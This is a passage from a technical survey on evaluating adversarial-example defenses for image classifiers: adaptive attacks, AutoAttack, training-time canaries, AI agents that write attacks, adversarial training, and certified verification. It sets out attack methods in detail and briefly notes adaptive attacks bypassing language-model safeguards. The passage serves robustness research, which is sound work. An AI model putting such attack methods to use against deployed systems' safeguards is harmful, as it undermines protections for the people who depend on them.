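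Designers also have little incentive to find the attack that works. After months of work on a defense, they hope the attack fails, because a successful one may leave them with no paper to publish. Carlini and colleagues ask designers at this point to try as hard as they can to show that the defense is ineffective. They warn that attacks often fail because of fixable mistakes in applying them. Outsiders rarely check the results. In 2019, about one paper re-evaluated defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. Re-evaluation is also slow. The team that attacked the 2018 ICLR defenses spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

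### The order of work

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues give a long checklist but warn against following it blindly, because a useless defense could pass every item. The guidelines and the thirteen case studies together suggest the following order for an evaluation.

The evaluator first restates the defense's claim: which changes the attacker may make, what the attacker knows, and what accuracy remains. Some claims fail at this step. One of the thirteen defenses compresses each image by keeping only its strongest frequency components. Its designers reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels, although changing 25 is enough to make people read a digit differently. They had made adversarial examples for the classifier alone and shown that compression undid them. An attack on the compression and the classifier together needed to change about 15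 pixels, the same as with no defense.

The evaluator next looks for the part of the defense that its robustness depends on, usually by reading the code. A defense based on generative classifiers used three networks, ten random draws per class, a score with four terms, and a detector. When Tramèr and colleagues printed the four terms, only one differed much between classes. Running PGD on that term alone reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the whole defense also relied on features from one ordinary network, so they perturbed inputs to make those features match the features of an image from another class. This fooled both the classifier and the detector every time.

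Removing parts of a defense can also show where its real robustness comes from. With ME-Net's preprocessing switched off, the classifier kept about 10% accuracy under attack, apparently because it had been trained on images with missing pixels. For a randomized defense, Carlini and colleagues recommend attacking it first with the random numbers fixed. If the attack still fails, it probably has a fault, since randomness can't be what stopped it.

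The choice of loss comes third. Asymmetrical adversarial training is a good example, because Tramèr's team thought its designers had done everything right and expected it to hold. It gives each class $i$ a detector with score $h_i$. One version picks the class with the highest score and rejects the image if that score is too low. The designers' attack maximized the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct detector gives 4 and the best wrong one gives 1. A change that adds 5 to both raises the loss from 1 to 6 without changing the label. The new attack picks a wrong class $t$ and maximizes

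$$L(x',t) = \begin{cases} h_t(x') - \max_{i \neq t} h_i(x') & \text{while this difference is below } \kappa \\ h_t(x') & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

where $\kappa$ is a small positive number. The attack first makes class $t$ win, and only then raises its score to avoid rejection. The evaluator runs it for each of the nine wrong classes and keeps the best result. This reduced accuracy from 55% to 37%, with a false positive rate of 5%.

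The evaluator then optimizes the loss, normally with PGD from several random starting points, and adds BPDA or averaging over random draws only if the defense requires them. To check for convergence, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps. If the attack then succeeds on more images, it had not converged. For changes of up to 8/255, white-box attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though one published attack needed a million. Evaluators also need more than a smooth loss curve. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded every step of PGD on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The loss curves of adversarially trained networks looked alike even when their robust accuracy differed substantially. The number of steps before the label changed distinguished these networks better.

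The evaluator next runs gradient-free attacks, mainly to test for gradient masking. Some use the model's score for each class, while others use only its final label and can need more than 100,000 queries per image. The evaluator compares their results with those of the white-box attack for each image, because an average can hide images on which only the gradient-free attack succeeds. Current gradient-free attacks do poorly against randomized defenses, so their failure against one is only weak evidence that it is robust.

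An attacker can also query the defense and train a substitute model on the labels it returns. This substitute copies the defense more closely than one trained on the original labels. *Beware the Black-Box* used such substitutes against nine defenses, including four of the thirteen. Seven of the nine improved on an undefended network by less than 25%.

Finally, the evaluator saves the adversarial images and checks them with a separate program, which measures their distance from the originals and runs the unmodified defense on them. This check would have caught the bug in the first published break of Ensemble Everything Everywhere.

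There is no fixed rule for when to stop trying to improve an attack. Tramèr's team stopped at 37% accuracy for asymmetrical adversarial training because the defense was simple, showed no sign of gradient masking, and lost only one more point when they doubled the attack steps and used ten random starts. They thought a much lower figure was unlikely but said they could not rule it out.

### AutoAttack and its limits

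Much of this work is the same for every defense. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, automated that part. Their package, AutoAttack, has no settings to tune and runs four attacks:

- APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD, with cross-entropy.
- APGD with a loss based on logits, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The loss divides one difference between logits by another, so multiplying all the logits by 100, as defensive distillation in effect does, leaves it unchanged.
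- FAB, which looks for the nearest misclassified image instead of the highest loss within a limit. It also aims at nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. It uses only the model's scores, not gradients, and makes up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it, because Croce and Hein found that attacks with similar overall success rates often succeed on different images.

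AutoAttack works well on models with usable gradients, but it cannot change its objective to suit a new defense. It had been run on four of the thirteen defenses, and it only partly broke two that Tramèr's team broke completely. It also can't be applied directly to most detectors. AutoAttack can overestimate robustness by a large margin. On CIFAR-10, adapted attacks lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack did, by about 17 points for DiffPure, 50 for Ensemble Everything Everywhere and 29 for the main dummy-class defense.

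Tramèr and colleagues give a general reason for this, which is that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. A designer can do this unintentionally by trying many variants and keeping the one with the best AutoAttack score, which may select for whatever AutoAttack handles badly.

AutoAttack also tests only one distance at a time. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model, and keeps the smallest change any attack finds for each image. If one attack needs distances of 1, 4 and 2 on three images and another needs 3, 1 and 2, the combined result is 1, 1 and 2. Sorting these distances gives a curve of robust accuracy at every limit, and two models' curves can cross. In the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, varying the ℓ2 limit moved 17 defenses by at least five places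 in AutoAttack's ranking.

One ensemble of attacks was built by repeatedly adding whichever attack gave the largest improvement per query, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. The attacks were chosen using 17 models, and the ensemble was tested on 13 others. Each method was scored by how close its whole curve came to the best that all the attacks had achieved together. With 12,000 queries per image, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 test models for ℓ2 changes and on 10 for ℓ∞ changes. Its largest gain over AutoAttack for ℓ2 was from 93.7% to 98.4%, but for ℓ∞ it gained less than one percentage point on every model.

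These small gaps suggest that AutoAttack was already close to the best standard attacks on these models. But all 30 models were adversarially trained, which leaves the gradients usable. Even a well-chosen ensemble of standard attacks would still struggle, as AutoAttack does, against a defense that hides its gradients or requires a different attack objective.

### Testing the attack

An attack may fail because it is weak, so Carlini and colleagues recommend trying every new attack on models known to be vulnerable, including some built for the purpose.

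A stricter unit test plants an adversarial example in the defense. The evaluator picks an altered image $x^*$ from the perturbation set around $x$, removes the network's last layer, and trains a new one that gives $x$ and its close neighbors one label and $x^*$ another. The rest of the network stays the same, including anything that masks the gradient. This guarantees that $x$ has an adversarial example, so the true robust accuracy over a set of such images is 0%, and any accuracy left after the attack is due to the attack's failure to find the examples. The original attack on Ensemble Everything Everywhere failed this test, and an evaluation using it would have reported 40% robust accuracy for a model with no robustness. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones.

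Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant their test cases before training. They borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors add unusual records, called canaries, to the training data and test whether the finished model gives them away. Here a canary is a training image with a deliberately wrong label, usually the runner-up class. To find images close to a decision boundary, Jung and Szyller train a reference model and compute

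$$m(x) - \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

where $m(x)$ is the lead of the correct class over the runner-up. The formula estimates how much of that lead would survive the worst ℓ∞ change of size $\varepsilon$, and the images with the lowest values become canaries. After training, the auditor takes the canaries whose wrong label the model has learned and searches for a small change that brings back the original label.

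On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images turned into canaries and a limit of 8/255, the results for three kinds of adversarial training were:

| Training method | Ordinary attack success | Canaries returned to their original label |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.8% | 91.1% |
| MART | 35.5% | 88.6% |
| TRADES | 38.7% | 64.3% |

The 91% figure applies to the canaries, not to ordinary images. Jung and Szyller chose the canaries because they were near a boundary, and each one's label disagrees with those of similar pictures, so it is not surprising that a small change restores the right answer. The comparison between the three methods is more informative, because ordinary attacks hardly distinguish them, while results on the canaries suggest that models trained with TRADES retain difficult training examples more firmly.

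Canaries can also test certificates. If a change within the certified distance restored a canary's original label, the certificate would be wrong. Jung and Szyller found no such case in two certified defenses, but the certificates were much weaker for canaries than for ordinary images. In a defense based on random noise, they covered an average ℓ2 distance of 0.06 for canaries and 0.45 for ordinary images.

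### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". They were thinking of tools such as AutoAttack, which run the same procedure on every defense. An AI agent can instead read a defense's paper and code and write a new attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests how well agents do this by giving them a defense's description and code and requiring them to produce adversarial images. A program then measures the defense's accuracy on those images, so no one has to judge whether the attack is convincing.

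The benchmark has two parts. One contains 24 defenses from a Google self-study course, rewritten so that students can analyze them easily. The other contains 51 implementations by researchers, which are often badly documented and depend on outdated software. The benchmark's designers started with 211 suitable papers but could run the code from only 46.

| Agent | Exercises | Real defenses |
|---|---|---|
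| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

These figures come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), presented in July 2025. In the March 2025 version, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. The two Claude models perform almost equally on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defenses as the other, so success on tidy code is a poor guide to success on research code.

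Published attacks had already broken some of the defenses, and the models may have seen those attacks in training. However, giving an agent the paper that describes the attack did not significantly improve its success rate. The benchmark's designers also caution that they simplified some defenses, so breaking a simplified version does not conclusively break the original.

The 2020 conclusion still holds for fixed tools, but by mid-2025 agents had automated part of the work. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* collects the agents' logs, which cover GPT-4o, o1, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, all released in 2024 or early 2025. Nobody seems to have published scores for 2026 models, which would probably do considerably better.

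In *Claudini (2026)*, AI agents developed white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, which the paper calls a step towards fully automated adaptive testing. If agents reduce the work this testing takes, they could ease the shortage of outside checks. Researchers seldom get credit for breaking a single defense, so published attacks tend to cover eight or more defenses at once, and outsiders never test many of the rest. Adaptive testing is needed beyond image classifiers. It has also overturned published claims about language-model defenses, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini (2026)* cites a 2025 study in which it bypassed most existing safeguards.

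## Why adversarial training has held up

Some of the defenses that Tramèr and colleagues attacked kept part of their accuracy because they used adversarial training. In adversarial training, the designer attacks the network as it learns and teaches it to label the altered images correctly. The finished system is an ordinary network with different weights and no purifier, detector or random step.

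### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst allowed version of an image. The outer minimum is the lowest average of this loss that any choice of weights can achieve. An exact solution with a low value would amount to a guarantee. When cross-entropy is below 0.69, the correct class has more than half the probability, so an image whose inner maximum is below 0.69 is classified correctly under every allowed change.

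Finding the exact maximum is intractable for a large network, so PGD takes its place. For their CIFAR-10 network, with a limit of 8/255, one pass of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point in its perturbation set.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run seven PGD steps of size 2/255 to raise the loss on each image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
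4. Change the weights slightly to lower that loss, then go on to the next batch.

The attack in step 2 always targets the current weights, so the network can't simply memorize a fixed set of altered images.

Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the maximum is exact, because the gradient of the maximum then equals the gradient of the loss at the point where the maximum occurs. Neither condition holds here, but Mądry and colleagues used the gradient anyway, and the loss under attack fell steadily during training.

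Suppose the average brightness of one pixel differs by 0.02 between two classes. The difference helps a little in classifying ordinary images, but an attacker who can shift the pixel by 0.031 can reverse it. Adversarial training therefore pushes the network to rely on cues too strong for the attacker to reverse. Adversarial training also needs a larger network, because the decision boundary has to avoid the whole region the attacker can reach around each image. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks predicted the same class for every image.

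### Little left for an adaptive attacker

Earlier adaptive attacks succeeded because the designers had tested their defenses with attacks that did not suit them. Adversarial training leaves much less of a mismatch to exploit. An attacker who has the weights can follow the gradients without BPDA or averaging over random draws, and the designers have already used the obvious attack on every training image many times.

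In principle, adversarial training could produce a network on which PGD fails to find adversarial examples that still exist. To check for this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended far apart but at nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. That loss was much lower than on an ordinarily trained network. They conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that isolated points with a far higher loss could exist, which such attacks would rarely find.

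The 2018 study of ICLR defenses supported the conjecture. Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in this defense and noted that its designers had already run all the relevant tests for them. Their attack left the CIFAR-10 network with 47% accuracy, slightly above the 45.8% the designers had measured. The public leaderboard RobustBench now lists 44.04% under AutoAttack, though the two networks may not be identical, since it lists a clean accuracy of 87.14% and the original paper reports 87.3%. Years of new attacks have therefore lowered the designers' figure by less than two points, while many other defenses fell to almost zero.

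The attacks tried so far have gained little against adversarial training, but nothing rules out a better one. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding et al., 2022) describes both adversarial training and certified defenses as "free from adaptive attacks", which is too strong for adversarial training.

### The leaderboard

RobustBench accepts a defense only if it has usable gradients, no randomness and no optimization loop at run time. Its maintainers argue that defenses that break these rules often just make gradient attacks harder. The rules exclude purifiers such as DiffPure, so adversarial training's dominance at the top of the ranking is weak evidence that nothing else works. Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks, and RobustBench lists a "best known" robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack score.

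In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 entry at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 was a network called WideResNet-94-16, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. The table shows selected entries from the same leaderboard:

| Year | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
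|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | None (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Unlabeled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks also grew over this period, so the extra images do not explain the whole gain. But the 2023 entry did better than the 2021 entry with a network of the same size and half as many images.

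The perturbation limit for ImageNet models is smaller, at 4/255. Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, ranks a large transformer called Swin-L first, with 59.68% robust accuracy and 78.62% accuracy on clean images. Ecosyste.ms dates the documentation's last change to March 2025. The model comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which adds a training stage where the network fills in hidden parts of adversarial images.

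### What more compute and data can buy

Adversarial training attacks every training image, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with ten attack steps, each training iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang (2024) names this extra computation as the main obstacle to scaling the method up, although larger networks and datasets had already brought record results.

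To predict what further scaling would achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss, which combined performance on clean and attacked images, with

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. More realistic synthetic images lower both $B$ and $E$.

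The fit showed that earlier record holders had used networks too large for their datasets. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million weights reached 71.59% robust accuracy, while the previous record holder reached 70.69% with 267 million. The fit also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited and perfectly realistic images. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs available in 2024. The researchers' best network took a little over $10^{21}$ operations.

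The ceiling seems to come partly from the test itself. AutoAttack fooled the best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the altered versions, and 727 of them no longer clearly showed the original class. For 39% of those 727, most of the human labelers chose the same wrong class as the network. If people labeled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the 727 images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

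This is a rough estimate because it relies on three labelers from one team. The attack targeted the network, so the estimate also does not measure how people would do against an attack aimed at them. But even the corrected figure leaves a large gap between the network and people, and the test used small pictures with only ten possible labels. For the much larger vision-language models now in public use, Zhang and colleagues call robustness to altered images "still largely unsolved".

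### When the training attack is too weak

The robustness a network gains from adversarial training depends on the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks on the fast gradient sign method, a single-step attack. With a large limit, it produced such a narrow range of altered images that the networks overfitted to them, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD. When the limit is small, the loss is often close to linear within it, so one step finds nearly the same images as PGD and the training works.

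Cascade adversarial training, the other defense whose claims survived the 2018 study, shows a milder version of the problem. It uses strong adversarial examples made once, on an earlier network, and only one-step attacks on the network being trained. It kept about 15% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.015, compared with over 70% for PGD training, according to Athalye and colleagues. Faster training need not fail this badly, though, since three methods that RobustBench describes as focused on speed have 43% to 45% robust accuracy at 8/255.

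### Components that subtract robustness

Designers often add a new component to an adversarially trained network and report a higher AutoAttack score. RobustBench lists several cases in which a better attack took the combined system below the network it started from:

| Added component | Data | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
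| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in the network's internal features. It looked like an improvement until evaluators attacked it with BPDA. The Neural ODE block, which passes the features through a differential equation, lost seven points when evaluators also tested it on adversarial images made using the original network.

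Additional attacks barely lower the robust accuracy of networks without such components. For the original network in the last row, extra attacks lowered it from 66.58% to 66.56%. On CIFAR-100, RobustBench reports that an attack published in 2024 lowered the leading network's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66%.

### Changes the network did not train on

Athalye and colleagues caution that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other distances. For example, changing ten of an image's 3,072 numbers by 0.15 each gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.47, which is within the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. But each change is almost five times the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, so the network has never trained on anything like it. Accuracy can also drop sharply just beyond the training limit, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack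 at its limit of 0.3.

Robustness to small changes does not always carry over to natural changes either. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained networks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavorable case, though. According to Ecosyste.ms, adversarial training helps on average across the benchmark's kinds of image corruption.

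### The cost in clean accuracy

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network on clean CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%. On clean ImageNet images, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, from 76.52% to 64.02%. Some loss is expected if the network has to give up faint cues that help on ordinary images.

Better designs recover part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, by Singh, Croce and Hein, combines newer architectures with a revised training scheme. Its smallest ConvNeXt network, similar in size to ResNet-50, has 72.72% clean accuracy and 49.46% robust accuracy, compared with 64.02% and 34.96% for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

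Designers can also choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, the training method that Bartoldson and colleagues used, minimizes

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{x' \in S(x)} \mathrm{KL}\big(F(x)\,\|\,F(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second measures how far an attacker can move the predicted probabilities from those for the clean image, and a larger $\beta$ gives it more weight. Another option is to mix the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. One such mixture on RobustBench has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. A single robust network trained with the same number of synthetic images has 93.25% and 70.69%, so the mixture gains about two points on clean images and loses about one under attack.

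### The attack nobody has tried

Whatever image PGD finds, its loss is only a lower bound on the inner maximum:

$$L_\theta(x_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', y)$$

Training reduces the left side, and a stronger attack raises it, but neither puts a limit on the right side.

A guarantee requires an upper bound on the true maximum. One small network from 2020 on the same leaderboard has one. Its accuracy is 32.64% under AutoAttack, and its designers proved that no attack within the limit can reduce it below 32.24%. However, it classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. RobustBench lists no proven minimum for the top-ranked network.

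## Certificates computed from the network's weights

To limit the worst case, a certificate can bound the margin instead of the loss. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, the margin is the lead of the correct class over its strongest rival:

$$m(x') = Z(x')_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x')_i$$

The label is right as long as the margin is positive. A verifier is a program that uses the network's weights to calculate a number $b$ for which

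$$\min_{x' \in S(x)} m(x') \;\ge\; b$$

If $b$ is positive, no image in the perturbation set changes the label. This guarantee doesn't depend on how an attacker finds $x'$, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. If $b$ is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive, because the image may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose to prove otherwise.

A network small enough to check by hand shows where the looseness comes from. It has two inputs and two hidden units:

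$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2$$

ReLU, the usual activation function, sets negative numbers to zero. The two hidden units are also the logits of the two classes. At the input (1, 0.5), the logits are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network predicts the first class with a margin of 1.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation replaces every number in the network with a range and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. If an attacker may change each input by 0.1, then $x_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and $x_2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. So $h_1$ is at least 1.3 and $h_2$ at most 0.7, which makes the margin at least 0.6 and the prediction safe.

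The true minimum margin is 0.8. Both hidden units stay positive, so the margin equals $(x_1 + x_2) - (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2$, and $x_2$ is at least 0.4. The interval bound is lower because it combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which would require $x_1$ to be 0.9 and 1.1 at once.

At a limit of 0.25, this error prevents certification. $h_1$ is at least 1.0 and $h_2$ is at most 1.0, which gives a bound of 0, although the true minimum is 0.5. In a deep network, every layer adds such errors, and the ranges soon become too wide to certify anything unless training has kept them narrow.

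### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps a formula for each hidden unit instead of only a range. At 0.25, neither unit's input can be negative, so ReLU changes nothing. The $x_1$ terms therefore cancel, and the method finds the exact minimum of 0.5.

Difficulties begin with unstable units, whose input may be positive or negative within the perturbation set. At a limit of 0.4, $x_1 - x_2$ ranges from −0.3 to 1.3, and ReLU has its bend inside that range. The relaxation encloses the bend between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the range from $l$ to $u$:

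$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(a - l)}{u - l}$$

Here the line is $0.8125\,(x_1 - x_2) + 0.244$. Since $h_2$ counts against the margin, putting its upper limit in its place gives a lower limit on the margin:

$$m \;\ge\; 0.1875\,x_1 + 1.8125\,x_2 - 0.244$$

This is smallest at $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.1$, where it equals 0.05. The true minimum is 0.2, so the bound is loose but still certifies the input. Interval bounds give −0.6 at the same limit.

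A unit that increases the margin needs a line below ReLU instead, and any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 is valid. Wong and Kolter (2018) enclosed the bend in the smallest possible triangle, which turned the search for the worst margin into a convex optimization problem. CROWN (2018) uses one line above and one below each unit, and works back from the output to a formula in the inputs alone. Its successor, α-CROWN, chooses the slopes of the lower lines by gradient ascent.

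So verifiers use gradients too, but a poor search does much less harm than in an attack. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so a search that gets stuck makes the certificate weaker but not false.

Interval bounds are still useful. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe them as more general than linear relaxation but usually looser.

### Branch and bound

At a limit of 0.45, the relaxation of the small network gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the margin, which is too low to certify it. A verifier can then split the problem at the unstable unit. Where $x_1 - x_2$ is positive, the margin is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. Elsewhere, $h_2$ is zero and the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.6. Both bounds are positive, so the certificate holds.

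| ℓ∞ limit | Interval bound | Linear relaxation | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 0.45 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Branch and bound repeats this on a large network. The verifier computes a bound, splits an unstable unit if the bound is not positive, and drops every branch it can prove safe. A verifier is called complete if, given enough time, it either proves the whole set safe or finds a counterexample, as this one does. But 30 unstable units allow more than a billion combinations of positive and negative, so the method depends on bounds tight enough to prove most branches safe early. The extension β-CROWN builds the condition of each split into the bound, in a form that graphics processors can compute efficiently.

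### Why exact verification is hard

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind in reasonable time. Verification is this hard because a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle.

Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 means true and 0 means false, $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ is 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds, so the sum of one such unit per clause is zero exactly when every clause holds. Inputs between 0 and 1 could also make the sum zero. Adding $\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - 1)$ for each variable rules them out, because this term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. Proving that the network's output never reaches zero then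 proves that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly determine whether any 3-SAT puzzle has a solution.

That result concerns the hardest cases, and many others are manageable. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a benchmark of 100 networks that encode such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four verifiers solved all 100 within a limit of about 100 seconds per puzzle.

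Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable units without changing the function it computes. The two best verifiers solved all 120 problems in a benchmark that included some networks rewritten this way. A simple verifier that combined PGD with linear relaxation, but never split a unit, solved 52.

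### How far verifiers scale

Eleven teams competed in VNN-COMP, a neural network verification competition, in July 2026, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). For each problem, a verifier had to prove a property of a network or produce a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

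Vibecheck came second, with 3,108 solved. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The simple verifier without splitting solved 1,551, so splitting and the other refinements roughly double the number solved on these benchmarks.

The table shows the results of α,β-CROWN on six benchmarks:

| Networks | Weights | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
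|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 5 inputs | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | about 70,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, weights of mostly ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

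These shares are not certified accuracies. For the transformers and residual networks, the benchmark designers removed images that basic linear relaxation could already certify. The VGG16 result is also weaker evidence of scalability than it looks, because it covers only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change.

Even so, verifiers have improved a lot. When researchers first verified the collision-avoidance networks in 2017, each problem took seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

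The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are tiny, and the attacker may change each pixel by only 1/255, yet more than a third of the problems remained unresolved. Their attention layers multiply parts of their input together, and straight lines enclose such products less tightly than they enclose a ReLU. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known adversarial examples, so the benchmark would rarely expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

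### Training for tight bounds

Verifiers do better on networks whose training has made the bounds tight. The designer computes interval bounds for each training image, works out the loss at the worst logits that those bounds allow, and minimizes it. Unlike the loss that PGD finds, this loss, $L_{\text{interval}}$, is never below the true maximum:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L_\theta(x', y) \;\le\; L_{\text{interval}}(x, y)$$

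Lowering the right-hand side limits what any attacker can achieve. But it also penalizes the network for loose bounds, which pushes it towards simple functions that intervals can bound tightly, even where a more complicated function would be just as robust. The MTL-IBP method reduces this effect by minimizing a weighted mix of the interval loss and the PGD loss.

Ladner and colleagues list six networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image:

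| Data and ℓ∞ limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

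At 8/255 the best certified accuracy is 35.49%, while the leading adversarially trained network keeps 73.71% under AutoAttack. Weak proofs explain little of this gap, because the verifier reached an answer on nearly every image. Even if every image that timed out were robust, the standard network's true robust accuracy would be only 36.83%. It is less robust than the adversarially trained network appears to be, and much less accurate on clean images. Most of the gap seems to come from making a network's robustness provable at all.

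At 2/255 the verifier matters more. The wide network has lower certified accuracy than the standard network, but also more than twice as many timeouts. If all the timeouts were counted as robust, the wide network would be at 74.61% and the standard network at 72.62%, so it is not clear which is more robust.

The unfinished runs also took about 35 days of computing in total, with 2,994 images timing out across the six networks. Cullen and colleagues consider both interval bounds and relaxation infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data because both methods need too much time and memory.

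### Lipschitz networks

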